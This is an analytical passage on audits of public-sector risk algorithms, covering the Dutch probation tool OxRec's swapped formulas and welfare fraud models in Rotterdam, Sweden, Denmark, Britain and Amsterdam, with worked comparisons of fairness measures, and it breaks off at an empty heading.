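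To measure the combined effect, the inspectors scored each of the 2.9 million possible combinations of answers twice, once as the designers intended and once as the service's software did.

| Risk category given by the service | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The percentage was never exactly right. For general reoffending, it was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points.

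The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), says that the faults affected about a quarter of recommendations, and DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) says the system was wrong 20% of the time. The report's figure is about 21% of possible combinations of characteristics, not of people. A rare combination, such as an elderly woman with a violent record and a drug problem, counts as much as a common one. Multiplying 21% by 43,500 would therefore not give the number of people affected. The service could find that number by rescoring its old cases with the correct formula, if it has kept the officers' answers.

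The same limitation applies to the finding that OxRec mostly underestimated risk. The swap lowered scores for prisoners and raised them for everyone else, so the balance between underestimates and overestimates depends on what share of the people scored were in prison. Three of the four options for time in detention are for stays of six months or more, which probably gives prisoners a much larger share of the combinations than of the real caseload. Overestimates may well have been more common in practice than in the table.

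Correcting the code would not make OxRec accurate, because "intended" means only what the designers' formula would have given. The Swedish records date from 2001 to 2009. When the designers tested the model on 15,401 Dutch people before its launch, it predicted far too much reoffending, so they scaled every score down by the same factor. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the model ranked the pair correctly 68% of the time in the Dutch test, compared with 75% in Sweden. The Swedish and Dutch definitions differed for 11 of the 13 inputs. For example, having a job meant paid work in the Swedish data, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

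The Inspectorate also examined three points tables that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It found no coding faults in them, but two had never been validated in the Netherlands, and the Dutch data used to test the third dated from 1995 to 2002. Officers could also easily misread the results, because "high" begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on one of these tables but at 50% on OxRec's general score, and officers see no percentage for the sexual offence tables.

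### Neighbourhood and income

OxRec's inputs include income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service answered that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, but other inputs can still act as proxies for it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both income and the neighbourhood score as likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, including evidence that they make the predictions substantially better and that no reasonable alternative exists. The Inspectorate found that the service had not met these conditions and had done nothing since 2020 to measure or reduce possible discrimination.

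The government defends the inputs on the grounds that they predict reoffending. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a set of answers to the lower house of parliament, the state secretary for justice agreed that research links neighbourhood, income and education to reoffending, and that ignoring such factors could make an estimate less realistic. The service would remove an input only if it led to unjustified discrimination. The service's director, Jessica Westerik, likewise said that enough scientific evidence had existed to include both.

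This answers a weaker objection than the Inspectorate's, because an input can correlate with reoffending and still add almost nothing to a model that already includes age, past convictions and drug use. Nobody had compared OxRec with and without the two inputs. In 2020 the service had said that the neighbourhood score changed the estimated probability by only 0 to 2% on average. That suggests the neighbourhood score did limited harm, but also that removing it would reduce accuracy very little. There is even less evidence on income. The Inspectorate did not calculate error rates by ethnic origin, so it is unclear whether OxRec has a racial gap as large as the one in Broward.

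### The pause and the repair

The Inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. According to *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a justice ministry note, a responsible pause needed careful preparation. But more than six months is a long time to keep using a score known to be wrong, when officers could have written their advice without it. They do so now, with a colleague reviewing the assessment instead.

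The service plans to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements. According to the government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 16 February 2026, the tool is "in development" and the Dutch validation is being repeated. The entry does not mention the swapped formulas. The ministry expected to report progress to parliament in autumn 2026.

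### Whether the scores changed decisions

The state secretary told parliament that there were no known cases of people demonstrably punished too harshly because of an algorithm. This is weak reassurance, because the Inspectorate did not investigate how OxRec had affected the service's advice or how courts had used it. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec's estimate, so the scores did reach judges. Westerik thought it very unlikely that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but she could not rule it out.

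Officers' final judgement matched the OxRec result in 78% of cases. They may have followed the score, or they may have reached the same conclusion independently from the same facts. The software showed officers the score just before asking for their own assessment, and a training podcast compared unaided judgement to tossing a coin. Both make deference more likely, but without a record of what officers thought before they saw the score, nobody can tell how often it changed their minds. ProPublica's audit also can't show how often scores changed judges' decisions, because it compared scores with later arrests and not with those decisions.

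Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026) reports that the Dutch government's economic research bureau argued in September 2026 that good predictions do not guarantee better results for society. The bureau said an evaluation should therefore cover the whole process, including the human decision and its consequences. It thinks standard methods from economics can measure those effects reliably.

OxRec is well suited to such a study. Researchers could compare advice from before and after the pause, although the new review by colleagues began at the same time and could account for any change. A stronger test would compare people with a general score of 49%, which is labelled "medium", with people who score 50%, which is labelled "high". The two groups are almost identical, so if officers recommended much stricter conditions for the second, the label would be the likely reason.

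## Audits of welfare fraud scores in use

An audit of a welfare fraud score can measure only what the agency's documents, software or data allow, because benefit records are confidential and nobody outside the agency can look up which flagged claimants were honest. ProPublica's reporters, by contrast, could use Florida's public court records to find out which defendants had been arrested again.

| System | What the auditors had | What they could measure |
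|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Working model, code and training data, but no labels | Who gets high scores, and which inputs raise them |
| Sweden | Results of checks, by group, but no model | Hit rates and error rates, but not their causes |
| Denmark | Redacted documents and interviews | Which inputs the designers chose, and how claimants experience checks |
| Britain | Ratios that the department published itself | How flags and hit rates compare between groups |

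### Rotterdam: a model without outcomes

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a trained model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of the data as a web page. The page's source code contained the records themselves, without names or fraud labels.

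The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, Dutch language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 small decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. It then combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. The label the model was trained to predict covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

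The reporters treated the top 10% of scores as flags. They first compared groups as they appeared in the data, then made copies of the data in which they changed one trait for everyone and left every other input the same. When everyone was recorded as a woman, 11.3% of people crossed the threshold, compared with 9.0% when everyone was recorded as a man. Recording people as women rather than men therefore raised the share flagged by about a quarter.

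Changing one trait at a time measures that trait's direct effect on the score but misses the effect of proxies. Parents were 1.7 times as common among flagged people as in the data as a whole. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share flagged rose only to 10.9%. Most of the gap for parents must therefore have come from inputs correlated with having children, such as past relationships, so deleting the question about children would have left most of the gap.

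Language had a larger effect, partly because about 20 inputs measured it. People were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when all of these inputs were set to poor Dutch as when all were set to good Dutch. Age had the largest effect, and changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.56. Young people scored highest, but the training data included few of them. Only 52 of the roughly 12,700 people in it were under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880.

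Lighthouse Reports also combined traits to create profiles of invented people. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. The reporters built these profiles from traits they already knew raised the score, so the figure is close to the worst case. Some of the profiles may also be implausible, such as a person over 60 with a small child.

None of these tests shows whether the model was wrong about anybody. Without the labels, the reporters could not tell whether young people or parents broke the rules more often. Even the labels would have been doubtful evidence, because many of the cases came from tip-offs and themed investigations, such as those of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

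The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases, so if the city was comparing hit rates, the model's was about 32%. At that rate, investigators would have found about 100 more violations per 1,000 investigations than with random selection, but would still have investigated about 680 people who had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the gain is small for a model that needed 315 facts about each person.

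Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had led it to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it came to regard the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. When it replied, the city was designing a replacement that it wanted to be free of any appearance of bias. Amsterdam had the same aim for its own model.

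Lighthouse Reports had similar access in France, where it obtained code and working model files but again no data on outcomes. France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has since had to defend its score in court.

### Sweden: outcomes without a model

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses records of 6,129 parents who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child in 2017 and whose claims Sweden's Social Insurance Agency then checked. The agency's risk-scoring model had picked 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. The agency refused Lighthouse Reports' requests for three years, and the reporters got the data from the inspectorate that supervises it. The inspectorate had investigated the agency's risk scoring in 2018 and concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment.

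| Comparison | Chance of being flagged | False positive rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, relative to men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background, relative to Swedish | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree, relative to degree | 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below the median, relative to above | 3.0 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

The figures in the first two columns are similar because the agency flagged so few people that a group's false positive rate mostly follows its flagging rate. The agency received about 978,000 applications and flagged about one in 200, if the 5,082 cases were all the model's flags, as the reporters assumed. The actual false positive rates were also low, under 1% for applicants as a whole.

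The result for women differs from the other three when hit rates are considered. Parents with a foreign background were flagged much more often, but those flags were also right more often, so the figures do not suggest that the model flagged them on weaker evidence. Women were flagged 1.5 times as often as men, and the flags were right slightly less often (0.93 times the rate for men). The agency therefore found about 1.4 times as many mistakes per woman as per man. The random sample showed that women made no more mistakes than men, so the agency was missing more of the men's mistakes.

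Even here, the random sample was small, with about 460 men and 590 women. If a fifth of claims contained a mistake, chance could hide a difference of about 5 percentage points between the sexes. A difference of that size would not by itself explain the extra flags for women. But the model picked only the riskiest one in 200, and two groups with the same average risk can differ a good deal at that extreme. Checking whether men and women did would require the scores, which the agency has not released.

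The agency later designed a fairness procedure, and Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through it. The first step compares a group's share of the flagged cases with its share of the random sample. A group fails if its share has doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points. Women were 56% of the random sample, so they could have made up as much as 78% of the flagged cases before the men's share halved and failed the test. People with degrees were the only group to fail this step.

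A group that fails the first step goes on to a second, which compares its share of all flags with its share of correct flags and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. This test is almost useless for small groups, because if a minority received 10% of the flags and all of them were wrong, the difference would be 10 points and the model would still pass. Every group in the 2017 data passed the second step, so under this procedure the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

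The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected more often is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This assumes that an investigation does no harm to an honest parent, and if that were true, the procedure would have no purpose. When the reporters asked why the agency had created one, it said only that doing so was appropriate. It also said its models were more accurate than random selection. It has refused to release later results, saying they would help people evade its controls, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2017 disparities persist.

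The agency's case for the model also depends on its estimate that fraud accounts for 800 million of the 1.3 billion kronor it wrongly pays out in this allowance each year. That estimate comes from a random sample in which caseworkers counted wrongly paid days without investigating intent. The agency then classed every claim with two or more such days as fraud, which covered nearly a quarter of the faulty claims. A cutoff of four days would have covered about 6%. Either figure could be closer to the true share, since the number of wrongly paid days is weak evidence of a parent's intent.

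### Denmark: documents and interviews

Amnesty International had the least access to the system it audited. *How We Did It*, Amnesty's account for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes two years of research into Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays Danish pensions and family benefits. The agency supplied redacted design documents but refused access to its code and data. Amnesty supplemented the documents with 34 interviews and two focus groups.

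One Danish model, called "Really Single", is meant to predict whether people who receive a supplement for living alone actually live alone. The documents included values for how much each input contributes to the score, and measures of unusual housing and residence contributed heavily. Amnesty argues that this makes families with more than two children and multi-generational households, which are common among migrants, more likely to be flagged. A second model, "Model Abroad", scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

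Living arrangements are at least relevant to a benefit for single people, whereas Dutch grammar is irrelevant to whether someone in Rotterdam has declared their savings. But a household can be unusual without containing a hidden partner, and only outcome data would show how often the model wrongly flags such households. Amnesty's findings establish a risk of discrimination, and the interviews show that checks frighten people; one claimant compared being checked to having a gun pointed at them. Neither the findings nor the interviews show how many people the models wrongly flagged, or whether this happened to migrants more often than to others.

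The agency gave the usual reasons for refusing, that the data were too sensitive and that disclosure would help fraudsters. It also said that it held no demographic data on the people it scored and overwrote the records of who had been classed as high risk. If so, it could not have measured its own error rates by group either.

### Britain: the department's own figures

DWP promised to publish a bias analysis after MPs on the Public Accounts Committee criticised it for not understanding the effects of its machine learning, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The analysis, which DWP published in July 2025, covers the Universal Credit advances model from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model flagged them and how often a caseworker then refused the flagged request, which DWP counts as a correct flag.

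Multiplying the two ratios gives refusals per head. If a group gets twice as many flags per head as the comparison group, but each flag is half as likely to be right, both groups have the same number of refusals per head.

| Group | Compared with | Flags per head | Hit rate | Refusals per head | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 | Consistent |
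| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 | Consistent |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 | Consistent |

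People aged 66 and over were flagged 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, with a hit rate ratio of 0.23. They made up only 0.1% of the data because few people that old can claim Universal Credit, and DWP advises caution about the figure.

Age was the only protected characteristic DWP tested, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. DWP requires answers from at least 70% of claimants before it analyses a characteristic. It acknowledges that the figures for nationality, illness and couples are not substitutes for figures on race, disability and marriage.

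### What a test of direction misses

DWP calls a result consistent when both ratios lie on the same side of 1. It reasons that if a group's requests contain more fraud, a good model will flag them more often and a larger share of those flags will be correct. The result for couples is consistent because they had fewer flags and a lower hit rate than single claimants.

However, the sizes of the ratios imply that a flag is much less likely to find fraud among couples than among single claimants. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 100,000 requests from single claimants, and caseworkers refuse 200 of those and approve 800. For 100,000 requests from couples, DWP's ratios imply 830 flags, of which caseworkers refuse 40 and approve 790. DWP would stop honest couples almost as often as honest single people, but would catch only a fifth as much fraud among couples. It would need 5 flags to find one fraud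 among single claimants and about 21 among couples.

DWP would have called the result consistent even if every flag on a couple had been wrong, because the hit rate ratio would then have been zero, which is also below 1.

The test is also oddly strict about non-UK nationals. Their hit rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of UK nationals, so a flag meant about the same for both groups, which is the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. DWP nevertheless treats the result as a reason to retrain the model. Retraining may be justified, because non-UK nationals were also wrongly flagged at least 2.27 times as often per head, but the test does not measure that unequal burden. People aged 55 to 65 were flagged far more often, and the flags were also much less reliable, so the model is open to objection on both grounds.

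Refusals per head count only the fraud that the model led caseworkers to find, so they do not measure each group's base rate. The control sample could provide an independent estimate for each group, if it is large enough. The ratios are also reliable only if caseworkers' decisions are correct. If some honest migrants are refused an advance because they cannot produce the documents a caseworker wants, those refusals make the model look more accurate than it is.

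DWP adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high rate of fraud among requests made in the name of young people, for example, does not mean that young people cheat more. This is a fair reason not to blame a group, but the score can still flag an honest claimant whose details resemble the ones fraudsters invent.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the nationality figures and closed the case in August 2026. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says classified material from DWP satisfied it that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model, and concludes that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. But a model can flag foreigners more often without using nationality, just as Rotterdam's flagged parents mainly through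 other inputs. DWP's published ratio can't be used to check the IMA's conclusion about EU citizens, because it covers all non-UK nationals together.

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* is much harsher. The civil liberties group calls the model "riddled" with bias and wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained disparities. It has also obtained internal documents that show disparities in several pilot models. However, its summary treats every disparity as a mark against the model, even though claimants who reported an illness were flagged about a third as often as others.

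### How much fraud the model stops

Unequal burdens are easier to defend if the model prevents a lot of fraud. DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective as the control sample, meaning that caseworkers refuse flagged requests at 2.9 times the rate they refuse requests in the sample.

DWP describes this sample as a mix of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This may mean that DWP draws the same fraction of requests from each category, so that the sample resembles requests as a whole, which would be consistent with the ratio of 2.9. It cannot mean that half of the sample were flagged requests, because the sample's fraud rate would then be at least half the model's hit rate, and the ratio between the two could not exceed 2.

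On that reading, the model's catch rate is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. If it flags 1% of requests, it catches 2.9% of the fraud. The ratio also gives a rough ceiling for the hit rate. DWP estimates that fraud and error made up between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances in 2024/25, or at most 7.5%. If fraudulent requests are about average in size, the hit rate would be at most 2.9 times that, or 22%. Caseworkers would then go on to approve at least 78% of the requests the model flags.

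*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official to MPs, put the direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refusals. A critic quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* noted that DWP's case for the model as necessary and proportionate rests partly on the scale of the fraud and the tool's effectiveness. Savings this small give little support to the claim of effectiveness.

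Schofield argued that DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more. In 2020 the NAO reported about 100,000 fraudulent advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. DWP's later estimates were £20 million to £85 million for 2021/22 and up to £60 million for 2024/25. Deterrence is plausible, because organised fraudsters presumably give up on a method that stops working.

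But the figures cannot show how much of the fall is due to the model. DWP started using it in May 2022, after the year covered by the £20 million to £85 million estimate, so any fall up to then had other causes. The two later ranges overlap, and DWP used a wider definition of fraud than the NAO had. Schofield credited the controls as a group and gave no separate figure for the model's indirect effect. He also said that DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, although the control sample, properly weighted, ought to provide at least a rough estimate. In July 2026 his department sent the committee a separate assessment of the model's effectiveness, listed as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

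### Human review and a day's delay

DWP found "minimal concerns" about discrimination in its assessment and decided to keep the model running while retraining it. It mainly defends the model on the grounds that a caseworker decides every flagged case without knowing that a model chose it. This protects honest claimants from some wrong refusals, but it doesn't change which claimants are flagged, which is where DWP found the disparities.

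DWP also notes that approved requests were delayed by a median of one day, the same as those stopped by its other fraud controls. That figure excludes any honest claimant whom a caseworker wrongly refused, and DWP did not break it down by group. If older claimants or non-UK nationals take longer to prove who they are, the groups with the most flags may also wait the longest.

The department has shown it can reduce the harm from a flag without changing the software. It used to suspend Universal Credit payments automatically when its system marked a claim as suspicious. In January 2024, Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs that the department had stopped after complaints from claimants and their representatives, Big Issue reported.

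### A new model for case reviews

DWP is now testing a model on a larger population. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model helps to choose existing claims for Targeted Case Review, and that staff will still make all the decisions. The method has changed since 2024, when *Universal Credit* (Western, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, said that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these reviews.

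On 9 October, about six weeks before the news report, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister gave none of these figures, replying that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (*Social Security Benefits*, Spencer and Greenwood, 2026).

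The parliamentary answer can be literally true, because neither the advances model nor a case review is formally a fraud investigation. The model sends requests to a caseworker to check before payment, and case reviews cover any kind of mistake. But DWP's assessment describes the model as a fraud prevention control and the requests that caseworkers refuse as "confirmed to be fraudulent". Someone who read only the parliamentary answer would not learn that a model had flagged thousands of people on suspicion of fraud, or that DWP had already published some of the ratios the MP requested.

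A case review can be much harder on people than waiting a day for an advance. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain", made worse because DWP did not explain them. The group expects DWP to review more than two million people by the end of the decade. The existing selection rules appear to have done worse than random checks, so a trained model could easily improve on them and still be little better than random checks. To show that the model does better than that, DWP would need to check a random sample alongside the model's picks, count the same size of error in both, and publish the actual hit rates for each group.

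## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam began designing its own welfare fraud model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city tested the model for bias before it could harm any applicant, whereas Rotterdam had a script for detecting bias but never ran it. Amsterdam then tried to correct the bias it found and piloted the corrected model on live applications, but dropped it after the pilot. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies seldom do. Smart Check was therefore a field test of recommended practice, and Galdón-Clavell notes that few independent evaluations of deployed public systems exist.

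### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes doubtful applications to the enforcement department. Its staff can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

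Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher hit rate and less bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model might spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since people who receive benefits in error may have to pay them back.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model, Smart Check, worked. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input. Each curve shows how much each value of that input raises or lowers the score, and the model adds up these contributions. Staff could see why an application scored high, which is much harder with the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses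 on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

A flagged application went through three officials before it could be refused. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department decided the claim.

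The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether it had been worth investigating. The city admitted that staff interpreted this subjectively. More than half of the training cases were labeled worth investigating, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The training data also had the usual problem of selective labels, since it included outcomes only for people who had been investigated.

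### Choosing a fairness measure

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) contains a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure, taken from the bias audit toolkit Aequitas. The choice depends on whether developers care about who gets selected or about errors, whether they trust the labels, and whether the intervention helps or hurts people. Because an investigation can hurt people, the tree leads to measures of wrong flags. Developers then choose whether to compare hit rates, false positive rates or false positive shares.

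Amsterdam chose equal false positive shares because it wanted every group to carry the same burden of needless investigations. It thought that comparing hit rates measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The handbook also mentions a practical advantage of this choice. A city can calculate a group's false positive share by checking only the people it flags, as long as it knows the group's size. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the people it didn't flag were honest, and it usually doesn't check them. The drawback is that a high base rate lowers a group's false positive share, which mattered in the data Amsterdam used.

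For developers who distrust their labels, the handbook recommends counterfactual fairness, which requires that the result stay the same if, say, the applicant's nationality were different. Amsterdam considered its own labels subjective, so it had a reason to use this approach. But according to the handbook, people rarely agree on how to model such changes, so the approach might not have worked any better than the one the city chose.

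### A model biased against both groups

In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

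Lighthouse Reports published a fuller breakdown for the first model. The last two rows below follow from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (implied) | 47% | 60% |
| Catch rate (implied) | 44% | 59% |

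Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, and 137 of those flags (39.60%) were wrong. Those 137 people were 25.86% of the applicants not worth investigating, so there were about 530 such applicants. The other 470 were worth investigating, a base rate of 47%, and the model correctly flagged 209 of them, or 44%. The same calculation for 1,000 non-Dutch applicants gives 597 worth investigating, of whom the model correctly flagged 354.

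Putting these rates into Chouldechova's identity gives back the published false positive rates, to within rounding:

- Dutch: (0.470/0.530) × (0.396/0.604) × 0.444 = 0.258
- Non-Dutch: (0.597/0.403) × (0.333/0.667) × 0.592 = 0.438

The implied rates come from the same published figures, so the match shows only that those figures are consistent with each other and is no evidence that the labels were right.

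The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the measures in the first three rows and on Hellman's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate, which is about 1.1 for them and 0.5 for Dutch applicants. But by the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. Cutting the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% would have equalised the city's chosen measure, but their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

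Base rates of 47% and 60% cannot describe ordinary applicants, since caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. They look much more like rates in the training data, which may also explain the gap between the two groups. If caseworkers tended to investigate Dutch applicants on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of the Dutch people they investigated would have warranted investigation. A model trained on those cases would then have learned that Dutch applicants were lower risk than they were. This is a guess, but it fits the city's finding about its caseworkers. If it is right, their bias against Dutch applicants helped produce a model biased against non-Dutch applicants.

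### Reweighting the past

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training:

1. It sorted the cases by whether the person's nationality was Western and whether the case had been worth investigating.
2. It gave more weight to Western cases that were worth investigating and to non-Western cases that were not.
3. It gave less weight to the other two kinds of case.
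4. It trained the model again, so that mistakes on the heavier cases cost the model more.

For example, if 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases are worth investigating, the standard version of this technique counts each Western case worth investigating, and each non-Western case not worth investigating, as 1.25 cases. It counts every other case as 0.83. Each of the four combinations of nationality and label then counts as 50 cases. Nationality no longer predicts the label, so an input that was useful only as a proxy for nationality loses its value. The model does not need nationality as an input to score a new application.

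Reweighting removes a distortion if the difference in the records came from biased investigations, but it discards information if the difference was real. The method works the same way in both cases, so the city cannot use it to determine which one applies.

In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. The gap in hit rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in wrong flags between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for, also grew substantially.

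When base rates differ, better information can still narrow several gaps at once, as in the earlier example of defendants in groups A and B. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorem when it calls results like Amsterdam's mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another in such cases. Reweighting adds no information about applicants, so a trade-off was likely in Amsterdam, but not inevitable.

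### The live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the Algorithm Register lists the pilot as running from April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and unlike in earlier runs, the scores had real consequences.

The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its hit rate was barely different from caseworkers'. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April.

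A project summary on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the model more positively. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, because more investigations with about the same hit rate must produce more wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports' account of performance is probably more reliable, because it worked from counts that the city supplied and published them. On bias, the summary's "inconclusive" may be the better description.

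### Why did the results change?

A threshold that was too low would explain the extra investigations. If the scores were accurate for the training data, about 56 in 100 training cases that scored 0.56 should have been worth investigating. But about half of all training cases were worth investigating, compared with perhaps 7% of ordinary applications. Among ordinary applications, the same score would mean about 56 problematic applications for every 585 unproblematic ones, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that problematic applications in the training data resembled ordinary problematic ones, and that the same was true of unproblematic applications.

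Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold contributed to the drop in performance, and says the city could easily have raised it. But the threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed. And if the city used the same threshold in its earlier, more successful tests, it doesn't fully explain the drop in performance either.

Chance may explain the pilot's results, and this possibility deserves more weight than it has received in the debate. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 49 wrong flags against 40, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, there would be 195 wrong flags against 160, and chance would produce such a gap only about 3 times in 100. The city also compared several groups, which made at least one chance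 gap more likely. The results for sex and nationality both reversed, which is less likely to be due to chance unless the two were closely linked among the applicants.

The applicants may also have changed. More than a year passed between the last application in the 2022 test and the pilot. If Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed less from each other in 2023 than in the training data, a correction designed for the larger difference would have been too strong. To check this, the city could compare the 15 inputs across the two periods and see which ones changed the scores.

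Finally, the way cases were labelled may have changed. An expert's agreement with a flag had no consequences for the applicant in the 2022 test, but an officer's agreement in the pilot started a real investigation, so officers may have wanted stronger grounds. The measured hit rate would then have fallen even if the model was as good as before. Because the labels were subjective, they could also have differed depending on which officers were on duty in each period.

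A different pilot design could have separated some of these explanations. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, leaving the city with no comparison group, although Pulitzer Center says that a human reviewed the same applications. The city could have had caseworkers screen every application without seeing the model's result, then investigated every application that either the caseworkers or the model flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. The pilot would also have needed to run longer. If about 3% of applications are fraudulent, as opponents of the project estimated, 1,600 applications include only about 48 fraudulent ones, too few to compare catch rates between groups.

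### What outsiders could check

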